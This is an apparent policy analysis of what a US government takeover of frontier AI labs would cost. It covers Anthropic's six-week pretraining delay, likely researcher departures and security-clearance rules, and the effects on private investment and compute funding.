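Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The main purpose was to make the model's weights more secure and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay.

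The rest of the company's research continued. However, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) teams to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei said the company would extend the delay if necessary.

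Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was talking about Anthropic's position relative to its competitors, and the company could lose much of its lead if a model arrived six weeks late. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thought the delay would make much less difference to how soon AI becomes dangerous. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's forecasts the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

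The forecast is so small mainly because research continues during the delay, and pretraining can use the results when it starts. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year. At that rate, six weeks of progress is equivalent to having about 23 percent more chips. The model arrives late but is better than the one originally planned, so later models can return to nearly the original schedule.

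In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same point about a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to limit how well models may predict text. If only pretraining slows down, better methods accumulate unused, and a company can catch up quickly once the limit ends. They also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into AI that can fully automate AI research, in which case delaying pretraining would hardly delay the most important work.

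The company does lose six weeks of the new model's help with research. If, for illustration, that model would have made research 6 percent faster than the current one does, the six-week delay would set research back by only about two and a half days.

Repeated delays have a much larger effect. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that applying the 14-day wait to every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. Each wait holds back the research that produces the next model, so the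 delays add up. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their similarity isn't independent confirmation. If a government project required a security review before staff could use each new model, the delay would recur with every model and would belong in the speed factor, r.

The two-to-three-day figure probably doesn't apply to a takeover that stops research as well as training. Researchers would have no new methods ready when work resumed, and nobody would have improved the existing models in the meantime. Six weeks without any progress would be a delay of the full six weeks (D = 1.4 months), about 17 times the effect of Anthropic's delay. Restarting experiments would take more time. At Anthropic's spending rate in the second quarter of 2026, six weeks of unused compute would also cost about $2.6 billion.

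While Anthropic waited, OpenAI and Google could continue, so one of them might still deliver new capabilities on schedule. But if the government stopped every American lab at once, no American company would be left to advance the frontier. Chinese developers would continue, and Amodei thinks the American lead over them is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic also chose when to wait. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay set Anthropic back even less than it appears. The date of a takeover would depend on politics and the courts, and could easily fall in the middle of a run. The checkpoint would preserve completed work, but the lab would have had no chance to plan other uses for 100,000 chips.

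## How many researchers would be lost, and where would they go?

A checkpoint is of little use without people who can continue the training run, and the government can't make them stay. A lab would lose researchers in two ways after a takeover. Some would resign because they no longer needed the job or didn't want to do it for the government. Others would want to stay, but security rules would exclude them because they aren't US citizens or are still waiting for a background check. The government has more control over the second loss because it writes those rules.

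Labs lose staff every year in any case, so only departures beyond the usual number count as a transition cost.

### The gap in pay

Anthropic's staff cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per worker per month (Kabir 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). Stock awards made up $1.1 billion of that total (杨 2026, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*). At this rate, the company's staff costs are roughly $1.3 million per person per year. These averages cover all 5,300 employees, not only researchers, so leading researchers presumably receive much more.

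The government's usual pay scales stop far below this.

| Employer | Annual pay per person |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, average including stock | About $1.3 million |
| Anthropic, average without stock | About $450,000, including benefits and payroll tax |
| Civil service, top of the general pay scale | Just under $200,000 |
| Civil service, limited number of "critical" posts | About $250,000, or more with the president's approval |
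| Government contractor, most it can charge the government for one employee | $671,000 in 2025, with exemptions for scarce specialists |

Schneier and Sanders want civil service pay for a nationalized lab, which would cut the average Anthropic employee's income by about 85 percent. A contractor-operated laboratory could pay much more, because agencies can exempt scientists and engineers whose skills they need from the limit on contractor pay. The government could therefore roughly match current cash salaries without changing the law. Replacing the stock would be harder, because a public project has no shares that might rise in value, and Congress might not want to pay individual researchers millions of dollars a year.

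### Rich enough to quit

A buyout could also leave researchers with no need for a salary. At Anthropic's IPO price, its employees held about $232 billion of stock, or $44 million each, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). If that total includes the seven cofounders, who hold about $139 billion between them, the average for the other employees is about $17.5 million. At least 400 early employees have $100 million or more, so the rest would average less than $11 million, which is still enough to retire on.

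Staff can't yet sell all their stock. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of theirs on the first day of trading, and that another 35 percent can be sold after the company reports its 2026 earnings. A compulsory purchase of all the shares would turn the rest into cash at once.

Companies usually pay out stock awards in instalments over several years, and employees who leave early give up the rest. If the government paid out all of these awards at the takeover, staff would lose nothing by leaving immediately. If it cancelled them, the average Anthropic employee's pay would fall by nearly two thirds. If it took only the shares that carry control, the awards would stay in place but might be worth much less with the government in charge.

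Wealth doesn't necessarily make people leave. Several of Anthropic's cofounders were still working there in the summer of 2026 with stakes worth billions. J. Hallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a surprising share of core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. He thinks they stay for the mission, the prestige and the interesting problems. Fore reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic tries to select for this, and asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. But people who work for the mission may leave if a new owner changes it, and a higher salary probably wouldn't keep them.

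### What staff did when they had cause to leave

The largest revolt at a frontier lab began on November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The company had about 770 employees, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. Within days, 738 of them, or 96 percent, had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within a week, and hardly anyone left.

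This is good evidence that a lab's staff can act together very quickly. It is weaker evidence that they would walk out on a government, because in 2023 they had little to lose by leaving. Microsoft had offered them all jobs at the same pay, and it already ran the computers that OpenAI used. Staying under the old board looked likely to lose them money, since the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. In a government takeover, staff might well have a financial reason to cooperate, at least until the government had paid for their shares. And if the government took every frontier lab, no company with a comparable research programme would be left to make an equivalent offer.

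In 2025 Meta tried to hire individual researchers away from other labs with money. It offered some of them packages worth tens of millions of dollars or more, and paid about $14 billion for a large stake in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive came to run Meta's new Superintelligence Lab. Meta hired a group of well-known people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, became chief scientist and was still in the job in July 2026. But others turned Meta down, and at least two recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks.

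The new team didn't quickly make Meta a leader either. Hallard judged in 2026 that the company still hadn't rejoined the top American labs. A shortage of chips doesn't explain this well, because Meta's frontier lab had about as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. A government that lost a working team would have trouble buying another, even with a budget like Meta's. The same evidence suggests that people who left a nationalized lab would struggle to rebuild it elsewhere.

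In early 2026, people mostly left one or two at a time. SpaceX bought xAI in February, and within about ten days two more of xAI's founders announced they were leaving, bringing the total to half of the original twelve. Others had left before the sale, so the new ownership can't fully explain the departures. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the company's agreement to supply the Pentagon. Hers is the closest case to a resignation over government control, but the agreement did not lead many others to resign.

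### What staff think of government

Researchers' values don't all point away from the government. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, should that become necessary. The signers included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by lab from shortly after publication:

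| Lab | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff totals behind these percentages are rough figures from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz thinks a much larger share of the most prominent researchers signed.

So some influential staff want the government more involved than it is. In the letter, though, they asked for a way to control the pace of the whole field, not for public ownership. A national project meant to beat China would be close to the opposite of what many of them had in mind. Some of the signers might welcome a takeover that made development safer but resign from one meant to make it faster. If the government nationalized the labs for the sake of speed, the project could therefore lose some of the people most willing to work with the government.

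A researcher's country of origin may also affect whether they stay. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes a researcher who left Anthropic after objecting to its statements about China. A government project whose official purpose was to compete with China would presumably give more researchers that reason to leave.

### Staff whom the rules would exclude

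Nobody outside the labs knows how many of their researchers are not US citizens. The most commonly cited estimate, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023 (cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*). Many of them are now US citizens. But the Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* reports that 70 percent of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields at American universities are also foreign. The Star reports that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab were immigrants, seven of them born in China.

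Visa records give a much lower number that is just as hard to use. The government approved 219 Anthropic workers for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026 (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). That is equivalent to about 4 percent of its current staff. The count excludes permanent residents, recent graduates working on student visas, and people with O-1 visas, which are for "extraordinary ability" and suit prominent researchers.

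How many of these people a takeover would exclude depends on which rules apply. Three sets of them matter:

- **Classified work.** Executive Order 12968, in force since 1995, reserves security clearances for citizens. An agency can give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a particular project, but only to information that the government could release to that person's own country, and only if investigators can check the last ten years of the person's life. The exception might cover a British researcher. It would rarely cover a Chinese one.
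- **Civil service jobs.** An order from 1976 closes most of these to non-citizens, even when the work is unclassified. Employees of a contractor-operated laboratory don't face this rule.
- **Export controls.** Under the Commerce Department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt. Others may need an individual licence, and they have to stay away from the controlled work while they wait for it.

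Export rules have already cut off a frontier lab's foreign staff from its best models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide and also cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Just Security notes that this didn't settle how future models would be treated, and that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees across the industry from frontier models. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was still describing export controls as a way to keep the labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil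 Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

Some supporters of a government project would see excluding Chinese staff as a benefit. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes insiders as a big security problem because a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, whom the Chinese government can pressure. The Department of Energy's national laboratories have nevertheless managed with a mixed workforce, approving about 3,200 Chinese nationals to work at their sites in the 2024 fiscal year, according to LatestLY's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. These approvals apparently gave only permission to enter and work, since a full clearance would require citizenship. In a January 2026 letter, several senators asked for a ban on Chinese citizens at the labs, arguing that vetting can't reliably identify people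 with ties to the Chinese Communist Party (The Washington Times, 2026). An AI project would probably face the same demand.

Citizens would have to wait for their clearances. In 2025 a first top-secret clearance took about eight months on average, according to an official figure that excludes the slowest tenth of cases. Agencies can grant interim access sooner, and they could expedite clearances for a few hundred important researchers. But clearances tend to take longer for people with foreign relatives and large foreign investments, who are common in this field.

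Just Security argues for a lighter system that matches the level of screening to each person's access. Most staff would get only a basic screening. People who test unreleased models would get a closer look at their foreign contacts, and the strictest checks would apply to the few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards. Under such rules the project would lose a small number of people from particular jobs, far fewer than if it classified everything.

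### Where the leavers could go

**Moving to a rival American lab** is the easiest option as long as some labs stay private. California law doesn't let employers enforce non-compete agreements, so a researcher can resign and join a competitor within days. If the government took only OpenAI and Anthropic, then Google, Meta and xAI could make offers to the entire staff of both. Researchers who accepted would still be working in the United States, but the project would lose them and might fall behind the private labs it was supposed to overtake. Hallard's fictional account of a government pressuring Anthropic ends this way, with the state in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

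If the government took over every frontier lab, researchers could no longer leave for a private one. They could still work at chip companies, banks or universities, but few of these could offer them frontier research. Taking over more labs would therefore probably reduce resignations, though it would also bring more unwilling people into the project.

Researchers could leave for a **start-up**. Former lab staff have raised billions of dollars for new companies, and the cost of a single training run wouldn't necessarily stop them. The example run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $200 million on rented H100s, though the experiments before it and the staff each cost much more. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, raised about $2 billion in 2025, but three of its founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026. After a takeover, investors would also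 have to consider whether the government would seize the next successful lab.

The labs themselves probably couldn't move to another country. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that the president could stop a company from leaving without asking Congress. Export controls would keep its chips in the country, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would let the president freeze its transactions with foreigners. Nearly all the AI data centres of Microsoft, Amazon and Google are in the United States. A company that abandoned its American assets would also lose its banks, its investors and probably its supply of new chips.

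Most of these obstacles don't apply to a researcher who leaves alone. Redwood Research accepts that the measures it describes probably wouldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own money, but it doubts that their expertise alone would be enough to compete with American companies. A researcher who left could not legally take the weights or the code, and would need a foreign employer with a great many chips. In 2022 the US government barred American citizens and permanent residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and some engineers quit Chinese firms as a result. It could impose a similar rule on AI research, though this would have little effect on foreign nationals who had already gone home.

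Google DeepMind's London staff could decline to join the project without having to move. If they did, Britain would have several hundred experienced researchers looking for work.

Losing researchers to China would hurt an American project most, because they would help the competitor that the project is meant to beat. So far, few of the best Chinese researchers in America have gone back. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of the 100 who had taken their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. But these researchers had been free to do the work they wanted, and the Carnegie Endowment also notes that China has become much more attractive because its own companies now train frontier models. Chinese citizens might be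 more willing to go back if an American project shut them out of the field, especially if it had absorbed every American frontier lab.

Visa rules would make some people leave the country faster. A foreign worker who loses a job currently has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave, and the Trump administration has proposed ending that grace period, as Rahman reports. Visa holders whom the project accepted might stay longer than they would like because of the same rule.

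Evidence from biomedicine suggests that federal policy can change researchers' plans quickly. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists in March 2025, soon after the government began cutting research funds. The share who said they were likely to stay in the United States was 21 percentage points lower than the share who recalled having felt that way six months earlier. That number is a poor guide to losses at AI labs, because only 8.3 percent of the people contacted gave complete answers and the survey recorded intentions rather than departures. The respondents were also reacting to disappearing grants, whereas a national AI project would presumably have plenty of money.

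Fortune's *'I don't think here is our home anymore'* (2026) reports that no national total exists for researchers who have actually left the country, but that physics PhD graduates left in 2025 at the highest rate in 30 years.

### A lab of 1,000 researchers

To compare the two kinds of loss roughly, suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 600 of them born abroad. Of those 600, 300 have become citizens and another 150 are permanent residents. No lab publishes these shares, so they are assumptions, as are the resignation rates below.

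In the mildest case, the government takes the shares and changes little else, and 5 percent of the researchers resign beyond normal turnover. In the middle case, it applies export controls to the 150 people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and half of them get licences. Ten percent of the remaining staff resign because of the new rules and the new owner. In the severe case, the government classifies all the research. All 300 non-citizens have to leave, 20 percent of the citizens resign, and 5 percent of the citizens who stay fail to get a clearance.

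| | Mild | Middle | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded by the rules | 0 | 75 | 328 |
| Resigned | 50 | About 90 | 140 |
| Still working | 950 | About 830 | About 530 |
| Slowdown in overall progress | 2% | 7% | 21% |

The last row comes from the speed factor formula, with only labour changed. In the severe case, labour falls to 0.53 of its old level, so algorithmic progress falls to 0.53^0.55, or 71 percent of its old pace, and overall progress falls to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.71, or about 79 percent.

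In the severe case, the rules do more damage than the resignations. Even if resignations in the mild case doubled to 100, overall progress would slow by only about 4 percent. Ordinary resignations look manageable for a large lab that keeps its foreign staff and working methods, provided the people who leave are roughly average.

In the severe case, the losses would cancel the benefit of pooling chips. If effective labour fell by 47 percent and never recovered, the middle estimate of the speed factor would drop from 1.1–1.3 to 0.8–1.0. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because researchers from the other merged labs could fill some of the gaps. If the project found equally good replacements within a year or so, the speed factor would recover.

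Waiting for security clearances would also delay research, and the decision about what staff could do in the meantime could matter more than all the resignations combined. If nobody could work on the models without a top-secret clearance, the project would lose about eight months of research at the start. If staff could do half of their normal work while they waited, the loss would be four months. If the research stayed unclassified until enough people had clearances, the wait might cause almost no delay.

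### How much a few people matter

Hallard disputes the calculation's assumption that researchers are interchangeable. He says that no lab has a reliable method for building a better model, and that much of the knowledge involved is tacit. Teams choose settings for large runs partly by intuition, get results that nobody can fully explain, and depend on a few specialists in areas such as model design and numerical stability.

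Hallard imagines three or four senior people leaving within a month. Their teams need new leaders, who have to learn systems that break easily. Managers spend their time on the reorganisation, and work slows down even in groups that lost nobody. In his scenario, work also slows before anyone resigns, which staff counts don't show. People stop working late, write cautious memos to protect themselves, and take twice as long over a job they dislike. Hallard says the scenario is invented, and he doesn't measure how large these effects would be.

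Share ownership strengthens his argument somewhat. The early employees with $100 million or more are the best able to retire, and they are also likely to know the most about how the lab's systems came to work as they do. A 5 percent resignation rate could do far more harm than the table suggests if a quarter of that group were among those who left.

OpenAI's history is the best evidence that a lab can withstand losing senior researchers. During 2024 it lost its chief scientist, its chief technology officer, its chief research officer and one of its leading specialists in reinforcement learning. In the same year it released o1, the first of the reasoning models that the rest of the industry then copied. Evidently a lab with thousands of staff can have several people who understand each important system. Anthropic's founders did build a serious rival after leaving OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, but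 they needed about two years to release a comparable product. They also needed a great deal of outside money and compute, which researchers who left after a government takeover might not get.

Most staff may also want to stay. Those who care mainly about the research would find the most chips, and perhaps the most capable models, inside the project. Others might stay out of patriotism, particularly in a crisis with China, or because they thought careful people should be involved. If the government took over all the labs, researchers would have few other places to do the same work. People who stayed for these reasons might not work as hard as before, though. Hallard himself expects researchers' bargaining power to shrink as AI takes over more of their work.

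His scenario differs from OpenAI's experience in how the remaining staff regard the company. In 2024 most of OpenAI's researchers had reason to cover for colleagues who left, because they still had shares that were rising in value, managers they had chosen to work for, and a product they wanted to improve. After a hostile seizure, the remaining staff might have none of these reasons, and recovering from the loss of the same four people could take much longer.

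## What would happen to the private money that pays for AI development?

The researchers who stayed would still need a fast-growing supply of chips, which private investors and customers now pay for. A government that took over a lab would become responsible for its bills and might also scare off those investors and customers, perhaps well before the takeover.

### Where the money comes from

Customers already cover most of Anthropic's costs. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 80 percent of it from businesses that pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In the third quarter alone, it took in $17.0 billion. It still made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a $974 million profit the quarter before, because it bought $5 billion of short-term compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings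 to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

The labs sell shares to pay for growth beyond that. SoftwareSeni reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026. Its stock market listing in November raised about $81 billion more, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single private round, reportedly the largest ever, according to Fudan University. OpenAI depends more on investors than Anthropic does. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Lichtenberg cites internal projections of a $14 billion loss for the year.

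The largest sums come from the cloud companies, which build data centres and rent them out. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027 (*Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Some of this has little to do with frontier AI. For example, about a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending was outside its cloud business.

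The cloud companies used to pay for construction out of profits, but their spare cash is shrinking. Over the past year the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by 70 percent to $62 billion. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in during the third quarter, so they have to draw on savings or borrow. Meta also relies on partners' money, and will pay only 20 percent of the $41 billion cost of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease once they open.

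### What Congress would have to replace

Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments totaled $900.9 billion in the last prospectus amendment before its listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion of the total whether or not it uses the capacity, though only as they deliver it (Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). OpenAI's commitments may be larger still. In November 2025, Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but that figure is now a year old.

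| Spending | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | $720–740 billion |
| Anthropic's commitments, year from October 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | $50 billion |
| Regular US defence appropriation, fiscal year 2026 | About $840 billion |
| All federal research and development, civilian and military | About $200 billion |
| National Science Foundation | About $9 billion |

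The first three rows overlap, because the labs' payments help the cloud companies recover what they spend on construction. If the cloud companies kept building, a government that owned OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay roughly $120 billion a year for compute. That is 60 percent of what the federal government spends on all research, but revenue from customers would cover a good part of it if they stayed. If the cloud companies stopped building and Congress had to fund the construction instead, the added spending would be nearly as large as the defence budget.

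### How the risk of seizure raises the cost of money

An investor who thinks the government might seize a company will want a higher return for holding its shares. The increase is roughly

extra return = p × (1 − c)

where p is the chance of a seizure in any year and c is the share of the company's value that the government would pay. With a 10 percent chance each year and payment of 70 percent, investors would want 3 percentage points more. If they expected full payment, they would want nothing extra, however likely the seizure. So much of the damage depends on compensation. Porcaro's idea of taking control through a few special shares would save the Treasury money, but it would also teach investors to expect a low c.

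A small change in the return investors require can greatly change the value of a company whose profits lie mostly in the future. A standard formula values a company at its yearly cash flow divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. If investors require 12 percent and expect 8 percent growth, they will pay 25 times yearly cash flow. If they require 15 percent at the same growth rate, they will pay about 14 times, or 43 percent less.

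A lab with a lower valuation can still raise money, but it has to sell a larger share of the company to do so. In May, Anthropic sold about 7 percent of the company to raise $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion. If investors had valued the existing business at 43 percent less, it would have had to sell about 11 percent to raise the same amount. Existing owners might then prefer to raise less and order fewer chips. Lenders to data centre builders would face a similar choice, because builders often borrow against the rent a lab has promised to pay.

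Some investors would wait. Epoch AI expects investors to fund AI in stages anyway, checking the returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. An investor who hears that Congress will vote in six months on a takeover has a good reason to postpone a data centre that will take two years to build.

### Hallard's spiral

Hallard thinks these effects would reinforce each other. In his scenario, Anthropic gets into financial trouble before the government has seized any chips or cancelled any contracts. The trouble begins with a public fight between the company and the government, followed by a few senior resignations. Investors realise that the government could requisition the technology they have paid for, so the company's valuation falls and it struggles to raise money. That casts doubt on whether it can pay for the compute it has ordered, which makes investors even more nervous.

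Hallard calls the next stage the bailout trap. The cloud companies are counting on the lab's payments, and its failure would hurt the whole industry, so the government guarantees its loans and compute contracts. In exchange, the government gets board seats, more reporting and more classified work. These slow the research, the models fall behind, and customers leave. The lab loses their fees and the usage data that helped improve its models.

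The spiral can start only if the lab needs outside money soon. Hallard describes labs that are far from profitable, with valuations of 25 times revenue and compute obligations in the billions or tens of billions of dollars. In late 2026, Anthropic's obligations are far larger than that, and the $1.4 trillion valuation it sought before listing was about 20 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. But it comes close to covering its costs, and it had $131 billion on hand before the listing. That money and the $81 billion from the share sale could pay its compute commitments for about two years if it had no revenue and no other expenses. Amodei has also said that the company orders compute on the assumption of growth near the bottom tenth of its forecasts.

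Anthropic would therefore still be able to pay for chips it had already ordered if a scare lasted a few months, but the scare could easily discourage it from ordering more. OpenAI has less protection because its losses are bigger and it hasn't yet listed its shares.

### What investors did in 2026

Anthropic's real dispute with the government is a partial test of Hallard's spiral. In February 2026, investors valued the company at $380 billion. Later that month, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms of service, then designated it a supply chain risk. By the end of May, investors valued the company at $965 billion, so the first step of the spiral did not happen.

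Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that its valuation could have risen even if investors had applied a discount for political risk. Its annualised revenue was about $14 billion in February, by its own account, and nearly $47 billion in May. Investors therefore valued the company at about 27 times revenue before the dispute and about 21 times afterwards. Such ratios usually fall as companies grow, so the drop isn't good evidence of a political discount either.

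A second test came in June. On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Three days later, President Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the Nasdaq index fell 4.2 percent that day, Nvidia 6.2 percent and the memory chip maker Micron 13.3 percent.

The takeover talk probably did little to cause the sell-off. Reporters blamed a strong jobs report, which made higher interest rates more likely. A second Fortune (2026) article said the sell-off had begun earlier in the week over doubts about how long the AI boom would last. Trump spoke late in the day, and the worst losses were at chipmakers, which neither politician had proposed to take over. The Nasdaq fell again the following Tuesday, which Choe (2026) treated as a puzzle in *Mystery NASDAQ selloff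 adds tension into a make-or-break week*.

On June 12, investors bought shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI, in what was then the largest stock market listing in history, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*. Trump had suggested a government stake in xAI only a week earlier. SpaceX's shares slumped within weeks, but Schneier and Sanders link that summer's mood to public anger at data centres and doubts about profits. By September, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting that investors were excited about Anthropic and OpenAI.

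Ordinary business news moved share prices more visibly. In late October, Alphabet lost almost 13 percent of its market value, or $500 billion, in one day after its results fell short of forecasts (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

None of this shows how investors would react to a serious attempt at seizure, because the June proposals were too mild or too unlikely to pass. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that the president had a small stake in mind, and Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026) reported that the talks were about companies handing over shares voluntarily. Sanders's bill was far more drastic, but Fortune (2026) noted that it had no other official cosponsors. If investors gave it a 2 percent chance of becoming law, they should have cut the companies' value by about 1 percent, which would be too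 small to detect on a day when the Nasdaq fell 4 percent.

Some investors might welcome a small government stake. The Forrester analyst Indranil Bandyopadhyay told DataCentreNews UK that some institutions would see a government stake in OpenAI as reducing their risk, while others would worry about how the company was governed.

Government seizure does not appear to have been a prominent concern in Anthropic's prospectus. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning of "disproportionate regulatory action", but Porcaro thinks the prospectus may not mention seizure at all, even though it covers possible human extinction.

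Economists have better evidence from places where seizure was a real possibility. *Hazards of Expropriation* (Jacoby, Li and Rozelle, 2002) studied farmers in northern China whose villages sometimes reassigned their land. Farmers used less organic fertilizer, which improves the soil for years, on plots they were more likely to lose. But the paper also estimated that secure tenure would have raised efficiency very little. *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon, 2000) compared countries and found that those with less secure ownership extracted their oil more slowly, presumably because wells need a lot of money up front.

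American courts protect owners much better than most of the governments in these studies did, so the effects may not be the same size in the United States. But people who fear seizure would probably still cut back first on investments that take a long time to pay off, as they did in these studies. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centres between seven and 40, so a fear of seizure would probably reduce spending on new buildings and power plants before it reduced chip orders.

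### Who else would feel it

**A lab that the government took over** could no longer sell shares to private investors, so it would depend on customers and Congress for money. Its customers could leave quickly. For example, many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or cancel with little or no notice. In June 2026, the company had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, which is less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate.

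Foreign customers would have the most reason to leave. They might not want to send company secrets to a laboratory run by the US government, or to rely on a service that Washington could switch off, as it in effect did with the export controls of June 2026. *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already warned in its prospectus that the government's attitude could damage its relationships with customers. If 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from foreign customers and half of them left, it would lose nearly $14 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, about a fifth of the compute commitments due in the coming year. Chinese models that companies can download and run themselves would be an obvious replacement.

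**Labs that stayed private** could win the customers who left, and perhaps the investors too. Hallard instead expects a single seizure to lower valuations across the industry, because it would show that any lab could be next. The price the government paid would probably decide which effect was stronger. Shareholders in the other labs would have little to fear if the government paid the market price, but good reason to sell if it took control at a discount.

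The private labs might also lose government work. Senator Tim Kaine says companies already worry that they can't win defence contracts against a firm the Pentagon has a stake in (Chalfant, 2026, in *Debatable*).

**Suppliers** would care mainly about whether the government honoured the lab's contracts. If it did, Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have a safer customer. If it cancelled them, the cloud companies would need new customers. They could probably rent out finished data centres fairly quickly, because demand still exceeded supply in October, according to Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood. But they would be less likely to start new ones.

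### Why the shortage would come later

A fall in investment does nothing to the data centres that already exist, and it affects new ones only after a delay. Epoch AI estimates how long different ways of adding compute take:

| What the money buys | Time until it adds compute |
|---|---|
| Rented chips, in small numbers | Almost none |
| Tens of thousands of purchased chips | About 6 months |
| A data centre | 1–2 years |
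| A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the wait, though Epoch AI thinks the true figure could be as low as four months. Exceptional effort can shorten the wait a lot. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas a site of that size usually takes one to two years.

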